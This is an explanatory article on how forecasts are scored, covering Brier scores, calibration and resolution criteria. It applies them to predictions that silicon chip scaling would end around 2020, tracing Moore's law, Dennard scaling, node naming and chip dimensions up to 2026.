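# How past forecasts of computing and AI progress have been judged, from the end of silicon scaling around 2020 to human-level AI

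## What a forecast must state before it can be judged

Since the 1950s, engineers, scientists and writers have published forecasts about computers and artificial intelligence (AI) that give dates. Most of the attention has gone to the end of progress in silicon chips, which many people expected around 2020, and the arrival of human-level AI, which could do the intellectual work people can do. Checking such a forecast requires a resolution criterion, a stated test of whether it came true, but many well-known forecasts did not include one.

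Gordon Moore's forecast of April 1965 includes almost everything needed to judge it. Moore was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), a short trade-magazine article about electronic circuits built entirely on one piece of silicon. He forecast that the most economical circuit would hold 65,000 components by 1975, up from about 50.

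Moore forecast the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Adding components at first lowers the cost of each one, because they share the same silicon and package. Past some point, defects ruin so many of the larger chips that the cost per component rises again. The number at minimum cost had been doubling about every year, and ten more doublings, a factor of 1,024, would take it from 64 to about 65,000. The forecast therefore states a quantity (components per circuit at minimum cost), a threshold (65,000) and a date (1975), along with an intermediate value of about 1,000 components in 1970. Moore expressed his confidence only in words, calling the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but seeing "no reason to believe" that it would change much over the coming decade.

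### Scoring a forecast

Chris Mack's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015) compares Moore's forecast with the outcome. In 1975 Intel, which Moore had since co-founded, was preparing memory chips with some 32,000 components, about half the number he had forecast. Moore had not stated a tolerance, so the forecast could be scored as a miss on a strict test or as a hit if an error of a factor of two is allowed. Hit-or-miss scoring also ignores the size of the error, so a chip with only 320 components would have been scored as a miss too, with nothing to show that the forecast was much further off.

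Measuring the error in years shows how far the industry fell behind Moore's forecast. His line of yearly doublings passes 32,000 in 1974, and the industry reached that number about a year later. The Los Angeles Times, in *Better, Cheaper Chips*, likewise counted nine doublings in the ten years, where Moore had expected ten.

A one-year error matters more on a two-year forecast than on a ten-year forecast. Dividing the actual waiting time by the predicted waiting time accounts for this. Chips took ten years to reach a level that Moore's line reached in nine, a ratio of about 1.1. An event that took thirty years instead of the predicted twenty has a ratio of 1.5, as does one that took three years instead of two. If the event has still not happened, the error in years and the ratio are both minimums. Chipmakers once expected extreme ultraviolet lithography as early as 2004 and were still waiting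 for it in 2015, so by then the error was at least eleven years.

These measures suit a forecaster who names a single date. The usual measure for one who gives probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

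The squaring has a purpose. If an event really has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so the best policy is to state what one believes. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

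A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so one missed date is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave a probability. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten unrelated events a 90% chance, at least one will fail to happen about 65% of the time. A miss at 99% is much stronger evidence of a fault than a miss at 60%, and the Brier score penalizes it more heavily (0.98 against 0.36). Twenty forecasts that all depend on chips getting cheaper will tend to fail together, so they test calibration far less well than twenty unrelated forecasts would. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without skill, by quoting the long-run average every time.

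Nobody has a record of this sort for human-level AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the arrival of human-level AI is a single event that has not yet occurred. They add that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-range, precise questions, such as whether an AI system will score above 90% on a named test by a named year, may not be well calibrated on long-range, vague ones.

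### How the record gets distorted

Vague wording can hide a disagreement even from the people who chose the words. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes a case from the US Central Intelligence Agency. In March 1951, Kent and the other members of its Board of National Estimates approved a paper that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds they had in mind. Kent's estimate was about 65%, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the rest of the board, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came, so the member who said 20% would have had a Brier score of 0.04 and the one who said 80% a score of 0.64, although both had approved the same sentence. Kent proposed a table that matched words to numbers, with "almost certain" at about 93% and "probable" at about 75%. Moore's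 "no reason to believe" is also too vague to be given a Brier score.

Selection bias is harder to see. People repeat spectacular wrong predictions for decades but rarely quote a correct remark that chips would improve somewhat next year. A collection of famous failures is poor evidence of how often forecasters fail, because nobody has counted the forecasts it leaves out. Fame can also distort the record of bold, optimistic forecasts. At a conference in 1964, Harry Knowles of Westinghouse forecast 250,000 logic gates (small circuits of a few transistors each) on a single wafer by 1974. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* reports that Moore, who was in the audience, thought this "ridiculous". A year later Moore made a forecast almost as wild, and people remember his instead. The remedy is to collect every forecast of a given kind from a given period before checking how any of them turned out.

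The other problem is a definition that changes after the event. Moore's 1965 forecast was about the circuit with the lowest cost per component. Moore later described it as being about "the most complex circuits available commercially", and the comparison with Intel's 32,000-component chip also uses the most complex circuit available. The two quantities may have been close in 1975, but they are different tests. The quoted rate has changed too. Many people cite a doubling every 18 months, which Moore attributed to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who was talking about computer performance. Moore objected, "I never said 18 months," and complained that people had come to use the term "Moore's law" for almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on logarithmic paper.

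### Transistors and Moore's law

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. In the main type used in modern chips, current passes between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a short channel of silicon. A third terminal, the gate, sits over the channel, and its voltage raises or lowers an energy barrier there. Lowering the barrier lets charge flow, which turns the switch on, and raising it turns the switch off. When Moore counted the components on a chip in 1965, he included resistors, capacitors and diodes as well as transistors. Engineers now usually count only transistors, because later chips consist mostly of them.

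Moore revised his first forecast ten years later in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), a talk to an engineering conference that split past growth into its causes. Yearly doubling from 1959 to 1975 comes to a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "device and circuit cleverness", mainly removing wasted space between components. Moore thought this source could supply at most another factor of four, because a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, already packed its components almost as tightly as possible.

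Without the contribution from cleverness, the sixteen doublings in sixteen years would have been a little over nine, or one every 1.7 years. Moore cautiously rounded this up, writing that the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade. Even at that pace, he expected chips with several million components within ten years. Engineers now usually use "Moore's law" to mean the two-year rate.

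Intel soon gave up on charge-coupled memory because it made too many errors, so the example behind the argument failed. The number of transistors on microprocessors still doubled about every two years, as IEEE Spectrum reported, while the number on memory chips grew faster. A judge who scores only the number forecast will rate this forecast higher than a judge who also scores the reasoning.

Chip companies began to plan around Moore's curve, since any firm that fell behind it would lose to its rivals. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", in a remark that Sarma and colleagues quote. A forecast that came true after an industry spent billions to meet it is weaker evidence of foresight than one that came true without anyone acting on it.

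### Dennard scaling and the end of rising clock speeds

Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, and more components do not by themselves make a computer faster. For about three decades, the speed gains came from shrinking transistors according to a companion rule. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out that if engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, κ, and multiply the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by κ, the electric fields inside keep their strength, so the smaller device behaves like the larger one. They tested this by building transistors at two scales with κ = 5, and the measured current curves nearly coincided once they rescaled the axes by five.

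The energy of one switching event is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by a factor of κ³. Each transistor switches κ times faster, and κ² times as many fit in the same area. These factors cancel, so power per unit of area stays the same. With the typical κ of 1.4 per generation, a chip of the same size, cost and power consumption could hold twice as many transistors and run 1.4 times as fast.

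| Change per generation (κ = 1.4) | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed, if designers raise it fully | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switching event | ÷ 2.7 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Power per unit area | unchanged | × 2 |

The right-hand column describes the problem that chipmakers met in the early 2000s. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains why voltages stopped falling. Electrons in a warm chip have a spread of energies, so a few cross the transistor's energy barrier even when it is off. The spread depends on temperature and does not shrink with the device. Each 100-millivolt cut in the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on, raises this leakage about tenfold. When thresholds were near 800 millivolts, the leakage was too small to matter. After repeated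 cuts, it became a noticeable part of a chip's power consumption, and designers had to stop lowering the threshold. They then had to stop lowering the supply voltage too, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the supply and threshold voltages.

Dennard and colleagues had pointed out this weakness in 1974, when they wrote that current below the threshold "does not scale as desired". Their warning was correct, but no list of famous predictions includes it.

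During the 1990s, designers raised clock speeds faster than the transistors themselves improved, by giving the processor less work to do in each cycle. Air cooling can handle a chip of about 130 watts, and by the early 2000s the fastest processors were approaching that limit. Raising clock speeds further would have overheated them, so clock speeds levelled off. Manufacturers instead used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip, which helps only when software can divide its work among them. Until then, forecasters could expect "twice the transistors" and "much faster processors" to both be right, but now the first could be right and the second wrong.

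### Why node names stopped being measurements

Forecasts about chips often use the name of a process node, a generation of manufacturing such as "7 nm" (nanometres). The number in the name once matched both the gate length, which is the length of the part of the transistor that switches current on and off, and the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Each generation made both about 30% smaller, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and doubled density.

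Samuel K. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020) traces how node names stopped matching transistor dimensions. From the mid-1990s manufacturers shortened gates faster than they shrank everything else, so transistors of the "130 nm" node had gates of 70 nm. Later, leakage forced manufacturers to change the transistor's shape, and gates became longer than the node name implied. Intel's "22 nm" transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates and a half-pitch of 40 nm. By then the number had "absolutely no meaning", said Paolo Gargini, who led the industry's roadmap, a document that projects chip dimensions about fifteen years ahead.

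Gargini proposed that the industry quote real distances, above all the gate pitch, which is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. Multiplying it by the distance between wires gives a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy. Another candidate is transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, but a density forecast must also name the circuit, because memory cells pack more tightly than logic. Factories were already making "5 nm" chips in 2020, with a gate pitch of 48 nm on the roadmap of the time. A forecast of "5 nm chips by 2020" would therefore have matched the label but been wrong by a factor of almost ten if judged by gate pitch.

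## The forecasts that silicon chips would reach their limits around 2020

Between 2003 and 2017, forecasts from a futurist, a physicist, a manager at a US defence research agency, Gordon Moore and two industry roadmaps put the end of some kind of progress in silicon chips near 2020. They agreed much more on the date than on what would end. Some predicted that transistors would stop shrinking, some that the number on a chip would stop doubling, and at least one that new computers would stop being faster than old ones.

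### Who forecast what

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who writes about the future of computing, predicted in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that flat silicon chips would reach their limit "before 2020". In 2013 he gave the early 2020s instead. His reason was that transistors would become too small to shrink further. Kurzweil (2006) reported that Intel expected their key features to be only a few atoms wide by 2022. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to take over from flat chips when they reached this limit.

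Moore gave several estimates of how long his law would last. Moore (2003), in *Keynote Transcript*, told a conference of circuit engineers that "another decade is probably straightforward", which sets a minimum rather than an end date. In April 2005, the news report *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore* quoted him as allowing "another 10 to 20 years before we reach a fundamental limit", because transistors were approaching the size of atoms. Mone (2007), in *Moore's Law To Flatten Out*, reported that Moore gave a range of 10 to 15 years, which puts the end between 2017 and 2022. In 2012, Scientific American's *Moore's Law* counted him among the industry optimists who thought there could be trouble in about a decade.

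Michio Kaku, a theoretical physicist at the City University of New York, made the most dramatic forecast in his book *Physics of the Future*, excerpted in Salon's *What happens when computers stop shrinking?* (2011). "Around 2020 or soon afterward", Kaku wrote, Moore's law would "gradually cease to hold true", and Silicon Valley might slowly turn into a rust belt unless someone found a replacement technology. A year later, The Register's *Moore's Law has ten years to run, predicts physicist* quoted him predicting a "collapse" in "about ten years or so". By July 2013, in Engadget's *Future soldier*, he had returned to the 2020 date. Kaku defined Moore's law as a doubling of computer power every eighteen months, which matches neither of Moore's versions. He also predicted both a gradual fading and a collapse, which are different events, and gave no rate of improvement that would distinguish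 either from normal progress.

Robert Colwell managed processor design at Intel before becoming a director at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military. At the Hot Chips engineering conference in August 2013, he gave 2020 as "the earliest date we could call [Moore's law] dead" and added, "You could talk me into 2022." *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says* (Merritt, 2013) quoted both remarks, but its headline presented an earliest date as a deadline. If Moore's law had held until 2030, the headline would have been wrong, but Colwell's first remark would still have been correct. He made a firmer prediction the next day, reported in Scientific American's *End of Moore's Law*. He used 2020 and the "7 nm" node for defence planning, but expected the industry to push on to "5 nm" even if it gained little. "I think the end comes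 right around those nodes," he said, which would be wrong if scaling ended well before or well after them.

The industry's own forecast came in the last International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), dated 2015 but released in July 2016. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) reported that, according to the roadmap, shrinking silicon transistors would no longer make economic sense after 2021. Semiconductor Digest pointed out that the previous edition, from 2013, had shown gate length continuing to shrink. But the 2015 edition's chapter on transistors, ITRS's *More Moore* (2015), still describes gate lengths below 10 nanometres for 2023 to 2030, perhaps in text left over from an earlier edition.

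A successor body, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), soon moved the date. In its white paper *More Moore* (2016), shrinking "saturates around 2024", with a gate length of about 12 nanometres and a gate pitch of 24. Each pitch has to hold one gate and one metal contact, and the contact needs about 11 nanometres, so the two together fill 23 of the 24. *More Moore* proposed standing transistors on end, so that the length of the gate would take up height instead of chip area. The headline of Merritt (2017), *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, again overstated its source. The white paper projected that engineers would keep using CMOS, the standard type of silicon circuit, after 2024 and stack the circuits.

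| Forecaster | Year | Date given | What would end | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Before 2020 | Progress in flat silicon chips | Features a few atoms wide |
| Moore | 2005 | 2015–2025 | Shrinking of transistors | Size of atoms |
| Moore | 2007 | 2017–2022 | Packing more transistors onto a chip | No new way to fit them in |
| Kaku | 2011 | 2020 or soon afterward | Growth of computer power | Leaking electrons |
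| Kaku | 2012 | About 2022 | Growth of computer power | Heat and leakage |
| Colwell | 2013 | 2020 at the earliest, perhaps 2022 | Doubling of transistors per unit area | Investment stops paying |
| ITRS | 2015 edition | 2021 | Shrinking of transistors | Cost |
| IRDS | 2016 edition | About 2024 | Shrinking of gate length and gate pitch | No room for contacts; weak control by the gate |

A date near 2020 can be calculated from node names. In 2003 Moore described "90 nm" chips in volume production and a line width that shrank to 0.7 of its previous value with each generation, lately every two years. Eight generations from "90 nm" lead to "5 nm" (90 × 0.7⁸ ≈ 5), which would arrive in 2019 at that pace. At the three-year pace that Moore called typical of the roadmaps, it would arrive in 2027. Both dates are for the label "5 nm", not for any physical length.

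### The argument for a limit

Kaku's argument was mainly about physics, while Colwell's was mainly about economics. 3D InCites drew this contrast in the week of Colwell's talk. The forecasters relied on five premises between them.

No device can be smaller than the atoms it is made of. Engineers did not dispute this, but it gives no date without an estimate of how far away the limit is. Kaku based his estimate on the wavelength of the light that prints the patterns. Ultraviolet wavelengths go down to about 10 nanometres, so he took the smallest transistor that anyone could etch to be about thirty atoms across. However, chipmakers were already printing lines much narrower than the wavelength. In 2003 Moore described how a light-sensitive coating of very high contrast made it possible to print lines a quarter as wide as the wavelength of the 193-nanometre light used. Moore had made a similar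 mistake before. He once thought that the industry would not go much below one micron (1,000 nanometres), a couple of wavelengths of visible light, and later expected it to stop at a quarter of a micron. Even the 12-nanometre gate in the 2016 white paper is about fifty silicon atoms long.

Electrons leak through thin barriers long before the barriers are one atom wide. In quantum mechanics, an electron has some chance of crossing a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. This is called tunnelling, and it becomes much more likely as the barrier gets thinner. Kaku expected this leakage to make chips fail when their thinnest layer was about five atoms across. The effect is real, but chips were already close to that thickness in 2003, when, according to Moore, the insulating layer under the gate was a couple of nanometres thick, or a few molecular layers.

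Engineers reduced this leak by changing the insulator's material. The gate's control over the channel depends on its capacitance, which is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant (a measure of how strongly it responds to an electric field) divided by its thickness. A material with five times the constant can be five times as thick and give the same capacitance, while far fewer electrons tunnel through it. Moore showed an experimental insulator that raised the capacitance by about 50% and cut the leakage a hundredfold. By 2015 such insulators were in production, though ITRS expected diminishing returns from materials with still higher constants. So the five-atom layer was a problem that engineers could work around, at least once.

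Changing the insulator does not fix the other leak, the current from source to drain that had already stopped voltages from falling. At room temperature, a conventional transistor needs at least 60 millivolts of gate voltage to change that current tenfold. This minimum is (kT/q) × ln 10, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. Cutting the current by a factor of 100,000 therefore takes at least 300 millivolts, however small the transistor is. In a very short channel, the drain voltage also lowers the barrier that holds this current back, so the gate loses control of the current. For this reason, the 2016 white paper projected that gate length would stop shrinking near 12 nanometres.

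Chipmakers responded by changing the shape of the transistor. In 2003 Moore showed a transistor with a gate on three sides of the silicon channel, and Intel was selling chips with this design by 2012. The IRDS forecast that gates surrounding the channel completely would begin to replace three-sided gates after 2019.

Heat limits how many transistors can run at once, and it had already caused an optimistic forecast to fail. In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, forecast that processors would run at 30 gigahertz by 2010. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* compares this with an Intel chip from 2004 that ran at 3.8 gigahertz, a speed that standard processors had still not doubled ten years later.

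With clock speeds nearly flat, the main concern became how many transistors a chip could switch on without exceeding its power limit. A phone's battery and case set a fixed limit on its power, but designers want twice as many logic gates in each generation. IRDS projected that each generation would use about 36% less energy per switching event. A chip with twice the gates, all switching at the old rate, would then use 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 times as much power. After three generations it would use 2.1 times as much, so fewer than half of the gates could switch at the old rate within the original power limit.

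Heat is a physical limit, but how much of it a product can tolerate depends partly on cost and comfort. As Moore put it, "I don't want a kilowatt in my laptop." Engineers proposed switching off idle transistors, dividing work among parallel circuits, and combining fast, leaky transistors on the same chip with slower ones that leak less. These measures don't restore the old gains. But heat is mainly a reason to expect smaller speed gains from each new generation, and a weaker reason to think that manufacturers would be unable to make transistors smaller.

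The premise that patterning costs could rise faster than density is economic. Suppose a new generation fits twice as many transistors on a wafer, the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips, and processing the wafer costs w times as much. The cost per transistor is then multiplied by w/2. ITRS set a target of less than 25% extra cost per wafer, and at that limit each transistor would cost 37.5% less. If the wafer costs twice as much, there is no saving per transistor, even though density has doubled. If density rises by a factor of only 1.6, a 60% increase in wafer cost eliminates the saving.

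Wafers were getting more expensive because 193-nanometre light could no longer print the most closely spaced lines in one exposure. Manufacturers had to split a layer's pattern over several exposures, each with additional processing steps. The industry hoped to print the same pattern in one exposure with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength less than a tenth as long. Almost everything absorbs this light, including air, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors with dozens of layers instead of lenses. Moore pointed to a working prototype in 2003. In 2016, IRDS credited the technique with starting to slow the saturation by keeping costs under control, which is one reason IRDS gave a date later than 2021.

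Colwell's economic argument went beyond the price of patterning. In *The Chip Design Game at the End of Moore's Law*, Colwell (2013) told the designers at Hot Chips that "it will be economics that stops it, not physics". A chip company spends billions of dollars on a factory because it expects larger profits later. One new plant in New York State was then a $6 billion project, due to reach $8 billion. If a company as large as Intel merely doubted that the profits would come, it might not build. The firms that make the production tools would then stop investing too, and everyone else would be stuck. Moore had called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Colwell's argument implies that doubts about future profits could be self-fulfilling too.

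The usual objection was that the industry had overcome every previous obstacle. Colwell answered that those obstacles had been physical, and that from then on the industry had to solve the physical and economic problems together. But the two are hard to separate, because, as the National Academies' *Computer and Semiconductor Technology Trends and Implications* points out, revenue from chips pays for the research that removes the technical obstacles. Colwell's argument also explains why the end might come, but not when. His slides contain no cost or revenue figure that leads to 2020, and he took the date from the nodes where he expected the physics to become very hard.

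No replacement for silicon was ready. DARPA was tracking as many as thirty alternatives, and Colwell said that "two or three" were promising "and they are not very promising" (quoted in Or-Bach, 2013, *Moore's Law Dead by 2022*). Kaku thought molecular computers were more likely to replace silicon than quantum computers, which he did not expect until late in the century.

The obstacle was partly physical. Electrons move much faster in compounds such as indium gallium arsenide than in silicon, but the positive charges that half the transistors in a standard circuit rely on do not. The compounds' atoms are also spaced differently from silicon's, so layers grown on a silicon wafer tend to have defects. ITRS reported that decades of work on a good insulating layer for these materials had only recently begun to succeed. The obstacle was also economic, because silicon had a head start. Moore estimated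 that the industry had spent well over $100 billion on research, and a new material would have to match the result more or less in one step.

Most engineers who replied to this premise planned to keep silicon and build upwards, or to use the transistors better, and did not claim to have a successor. These plans matter more for Kaku's forecast than for the others. The first four premises imply, at most, that silicon transistors will stop getting smaller and cheaper. Concluding that computers will stop improving also requires assuming that there is no other way to improve them.

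### Who expected computers to stall

Kaku did draw that conclusion, provided that nothing replaced silicon. He asked why anyone would buy a new computer if each generation had about the same power and speed as the last. He imagined whole industries coming to a halt and millions of people losing their jobs.

Kurzweil, by contrast, expected computing power to keep growing exponentially through the change of technology. Moore's view was closer to Kurzweil's, though more cautious. He expected a gradual slowdown rather than "an abrupt wall", after which designers would still have billions of transistors per chip to use creatively.

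Colwell took a middle position. He calculated that clock speeds had risen 3,500-fold from 1980 to 2010, while better processor design had added a factor of perhaps 50. Designers had been removing obstacles that kept chips from benefiting from faster transistors, and he doubted that companies could keep selling new chips if each generation improved by 10%. Yet he insisted that computing could still improve after Moore's law ended, through stacked chips, better cooling, better software and circuits specialised for one task, which might raise efficiency by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

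Colwell did not count those improvements as a continuation of Moore's law. One of his slides quotes, as an opinion he did not share, a claim that the law "should never stop" because computer builders would always find other methods. The engineers behind the 2015 roadmap disagreed with him. In their executive summary, quoted by HPCwire, they complained of "alarmist publications" and argued that the trend had survived for fifty years "by morphing from one scaling method to another". They considered stacking layers of transistors the next method. Under Colwell's list, a chip with two layers of transistors no smaller than before would therefore be evidence that the law had ended, while under the roadmap it would be evidence that the law had survived.

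The roadmap engineers did not promise the old gains in speed, however. Tom Conte, a former president of the IEEE Computer Society, told IEEE Spectrum that since 2005 the industry had been getting more transistors "but they're really not all that much better". In the 2016 white paper, the target was over 30% more speed per generation at the same energy, but the projection was 22% for circuits without long wires and only 9% for those that depend on the narrowest, most closely spaced wires, which have higher resistance. Someone who expected density to keep rising could still share some of Kaku's pessimism about speed.

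### Earlier end dates that passed

Kaku wrote that the industry used to dismiss physicists like him for "crying wolf". It had some reason to. Forecasters had predicted the end of optical lithography, the use of light to print circuits, in 1977 and again in 1986, but factories were still using it in 2014. Kurzweil recalled that the first predictions of the end of Moore's law had given 2002 as the date. In about 2004, engineers were passing around a chart on which the share of working chips fell with each new generation, suggesting that production would soon collapse. Five generations later the share was good. The chart was based on the assumption that the number of layers in a chip would grow faster than it did, and it did not account for how much manufacturers would reduce the defects in each layer.

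By March 2016, people were joking about these forecasts. *The Economist on the End of Moore's Law* (McLellan, 2016) repeats a joke from *The Economist* that the number of people predicting the end of Moore's law doubles every two years. Mark Bohr, a senior researcher at Intel, made a similar joke that the end "is always 10 years away". Colwell put Bohr's remark on a slide headed "Partial Truths".

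Bohr's remark implies that the expected date moves a year later every year, but Moore's forecasts slipped by only roughly two years between 2005 and 2012. The middle of his range was 2020 in 2005 and between 2019 and 2020 in 2007, and his date in 2012 was about 2022. Kaku's dates stayed between 2020 and 2022 from 2011 to 2013. The roadmaps changed more, from no stop at all in the 2013 edition to 2021 and then 2024. The agreement on 2020 was therefore steadier than Bohr's joke suggests, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the forecasters relied on the same node names and industry plans.

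Forecasters whose dates failed had usually identified the limit of one technique correctly, such as printing with visible light, but treated it as the limit of the industry. A 2005 article published by the Electrochemical Society used this history to argue against a near "Moore's Wall". The history does lower the odds that any particular obstacle will be the last. But it includes only the warnings that proved false, and clock speeds really had levelled off just when Intel's own managers expected them to keep climbing.

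Kaku repeated his forecast in November 2021, in *As the golden age of silicon comes to an end* (Kaku, 2021). He again described a layer five atoms across, electrons leaking out because of the uncertainty principle, and a Silicon Valley at risk of becoming a rust belt, but this time he gave no date. He said Moore's law was slowing down and "will eventually collapse", and that chips would reach the five-atom layer "in the coming years". Because the 2021 forecast has no date, the chips on sale in any given year can't show that it is wrong, whereas the 2011 forecast can be checked against the chips of the early 2020s.

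## What the end of scaling can mean, and what happened on each meaning

"The end of scaling" can mean at least five things: transistors stop getting smaller, chipmakers stop fitting more of them into each square millimetre, chips stop gaining transistors, transistors stop getting cheaper, or a single processor core stops getting faster. These trends continued together for about three decades, so forecasters seldom had to say which one they meant. *The End of Moore's Law*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, lists versions of the law for the doubling of the number of transistors, their switching speed, the memory on a chip and the capacity of disks.

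By 2026 the five trends had separated:

| What might have ended | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shrinking of the gate pitch | Nearly stopped, at about 45 to 50 nm |
| Growth of transistor density | Continues, but a doubling takes roughly six to ten years |
| Growth of transistors per processor | Continues, more slowly than a doubling every two years |
| Fall in cost per transistor | Small for the densest logic, about zero for a typical chip |
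| Growth in the speed of one core | A few per cent a year |

### Physical dimensions

The most advanced chips of 2026 come from processes that their makers call "2 nm" or something close to it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest maker of chips for other firms, began volume production in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. Apple introduced its first 2 nm chip, the M6, in August 2026, as Chen (2026) reported in *Apple gives 2nm debut to Mac, not iPhone*. Intel and Samsung have rival processes in production, although only 50 to 60% of the chips from Samsung's process work, according to TechInsights' *Intel 18A vs Samsung SF2 vs TSMC N2* (2026).

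Processes that share the label have different dimensions. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* points out that the three companies have no common standard for gate pitch, wire spacing or the height of a circuit block. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives a gate pitch of 50 nm for Intel's 18A process and 45 nm for TSMC's 3 nm process. It also gives the figure of about 48 nm that imec, a Belgian research centre that develops processes with most of the large chipmakers, uses for the 2 nm generation as a whole.

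The 2016 IRDS roadmap forecast that the gate pitch would fall to 24 nm and stop there around 2024. Two years after that date, the pitch is still about twice the forecast. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) reports that TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020 had a pitch of 51 nm, and that the first version of its 3 nm process, which entered production in late 2022, cut this by 12%. Each generation used to cut the pitch by about 30%. Two cuts of that size would have brought it from 51 nm to 25 nm, close to the forecast. Intel's gate pitch stayed at 50 nm from its Intel 4 process to 18A.

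The forecast failed partly because it left only 1 nm of each pitch for insulation. Vertical transistors would have solved this, and their arrival was forecast in the roadmap for about 2021, but the transistors in TSMC's 2 nm process are still horizontal. The 2020 edition of the IRDS raised the minimum pitch to 38 nm and moved the date for reaching it to around 2028. That pitch leaves 12 nm for insulation after a 12 nm gate and a 14 nm contact. Even this forecast now looks too optimistic, since imec projects 45 nm for 2028 and 39 nm only in 2038.

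The 2016 forecast was roughly right that the gate pitch would stop shrinking by the mid-2020s, but too optimistic by a factor of two about how small it would get. People who had expected shrinking to end near 2020 were therefore closer to right about gate pitch than the steadily shrinking node names suggest. Those who expected it to end because features had reached the size of atoms were wrong about the reason, since a 48 nm pitch is about two hundred silicon atoms across.

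IRDS kept its gate length limit at 12 nm in both editions, but this limit is harder to judge because manufacturers have become less willing to publish the dimensions needed to test it. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, complained that TSMC's conference paper on the 2 nm process omitted pitches and memory cell size, and that its graphs had no real units.

### How density rose without much smaller transistors

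Density kept rising because engineers redesigned standard cells, the ready-made blocks from which they build circuits. Each cell performs a simple function, such as that of a single logic gate, and designers arrange cells in rows rather than placing transistors one at a time. All the cells in a set have the same height, but their width depends on their function and the gate pitch. Height is usually given as the number of parallel wires, called tracks, that fit across the cell. The densest cells in TSMC's 5 nm process fit six tracks spaced 35 nm apart, so they are 210 nm tall.

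A shorter cell holds the same transistors in less area. But each cell contains two types of transistor side by side, and each needs a channel large enough to carry a useful current. Until recently, a channel consisted of several fins, which are thin upright walls of silicon. Engineers removed some of the fins and made the rest taller, so the transistor took up less area but carried a similar current. In the 2 nm generation, they replaced the fins with a stack of horizontal silicon sheets and wrapped the gate around each sheet. The stack fits several channels into the area of one.

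The wires that deliver power also add to a cell's height. SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* explains that moving them to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done in 18A, makes cells with fewer than six tracks more practical. Engineers have also narrowed the cells by placing contacts directly above the transistors and reducing the gap between neighbouring cells.

The next step would be the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), which stacks one type of transistor on top of the other so that a cell needs the area of only one. In 2020 IRDS expected it in 2028, but imec's 2026 roadmap lists it as a candidate for production in 2033.

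imec's figures make it possible to calculate how much all this might achieve. Multiplying the gate pitch by the cell height gives the footprint, the basic unit of area that a set of cells is built on. At the 2 nm node it is 48 × 132 = 6,336 square nanometres.

| imec's node | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Footprint (nm²) | Density relative to 2 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 2025 | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | 1.0 |
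| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 3.2 |

The gain over 13 years is a factor of 6,336 / 1,950 ≈ 3.2. The doubling time is 13 × ln 2 / ln 3.2, or between seven and eight years. Doubling every two years would give a factor of about 90 over the same period.

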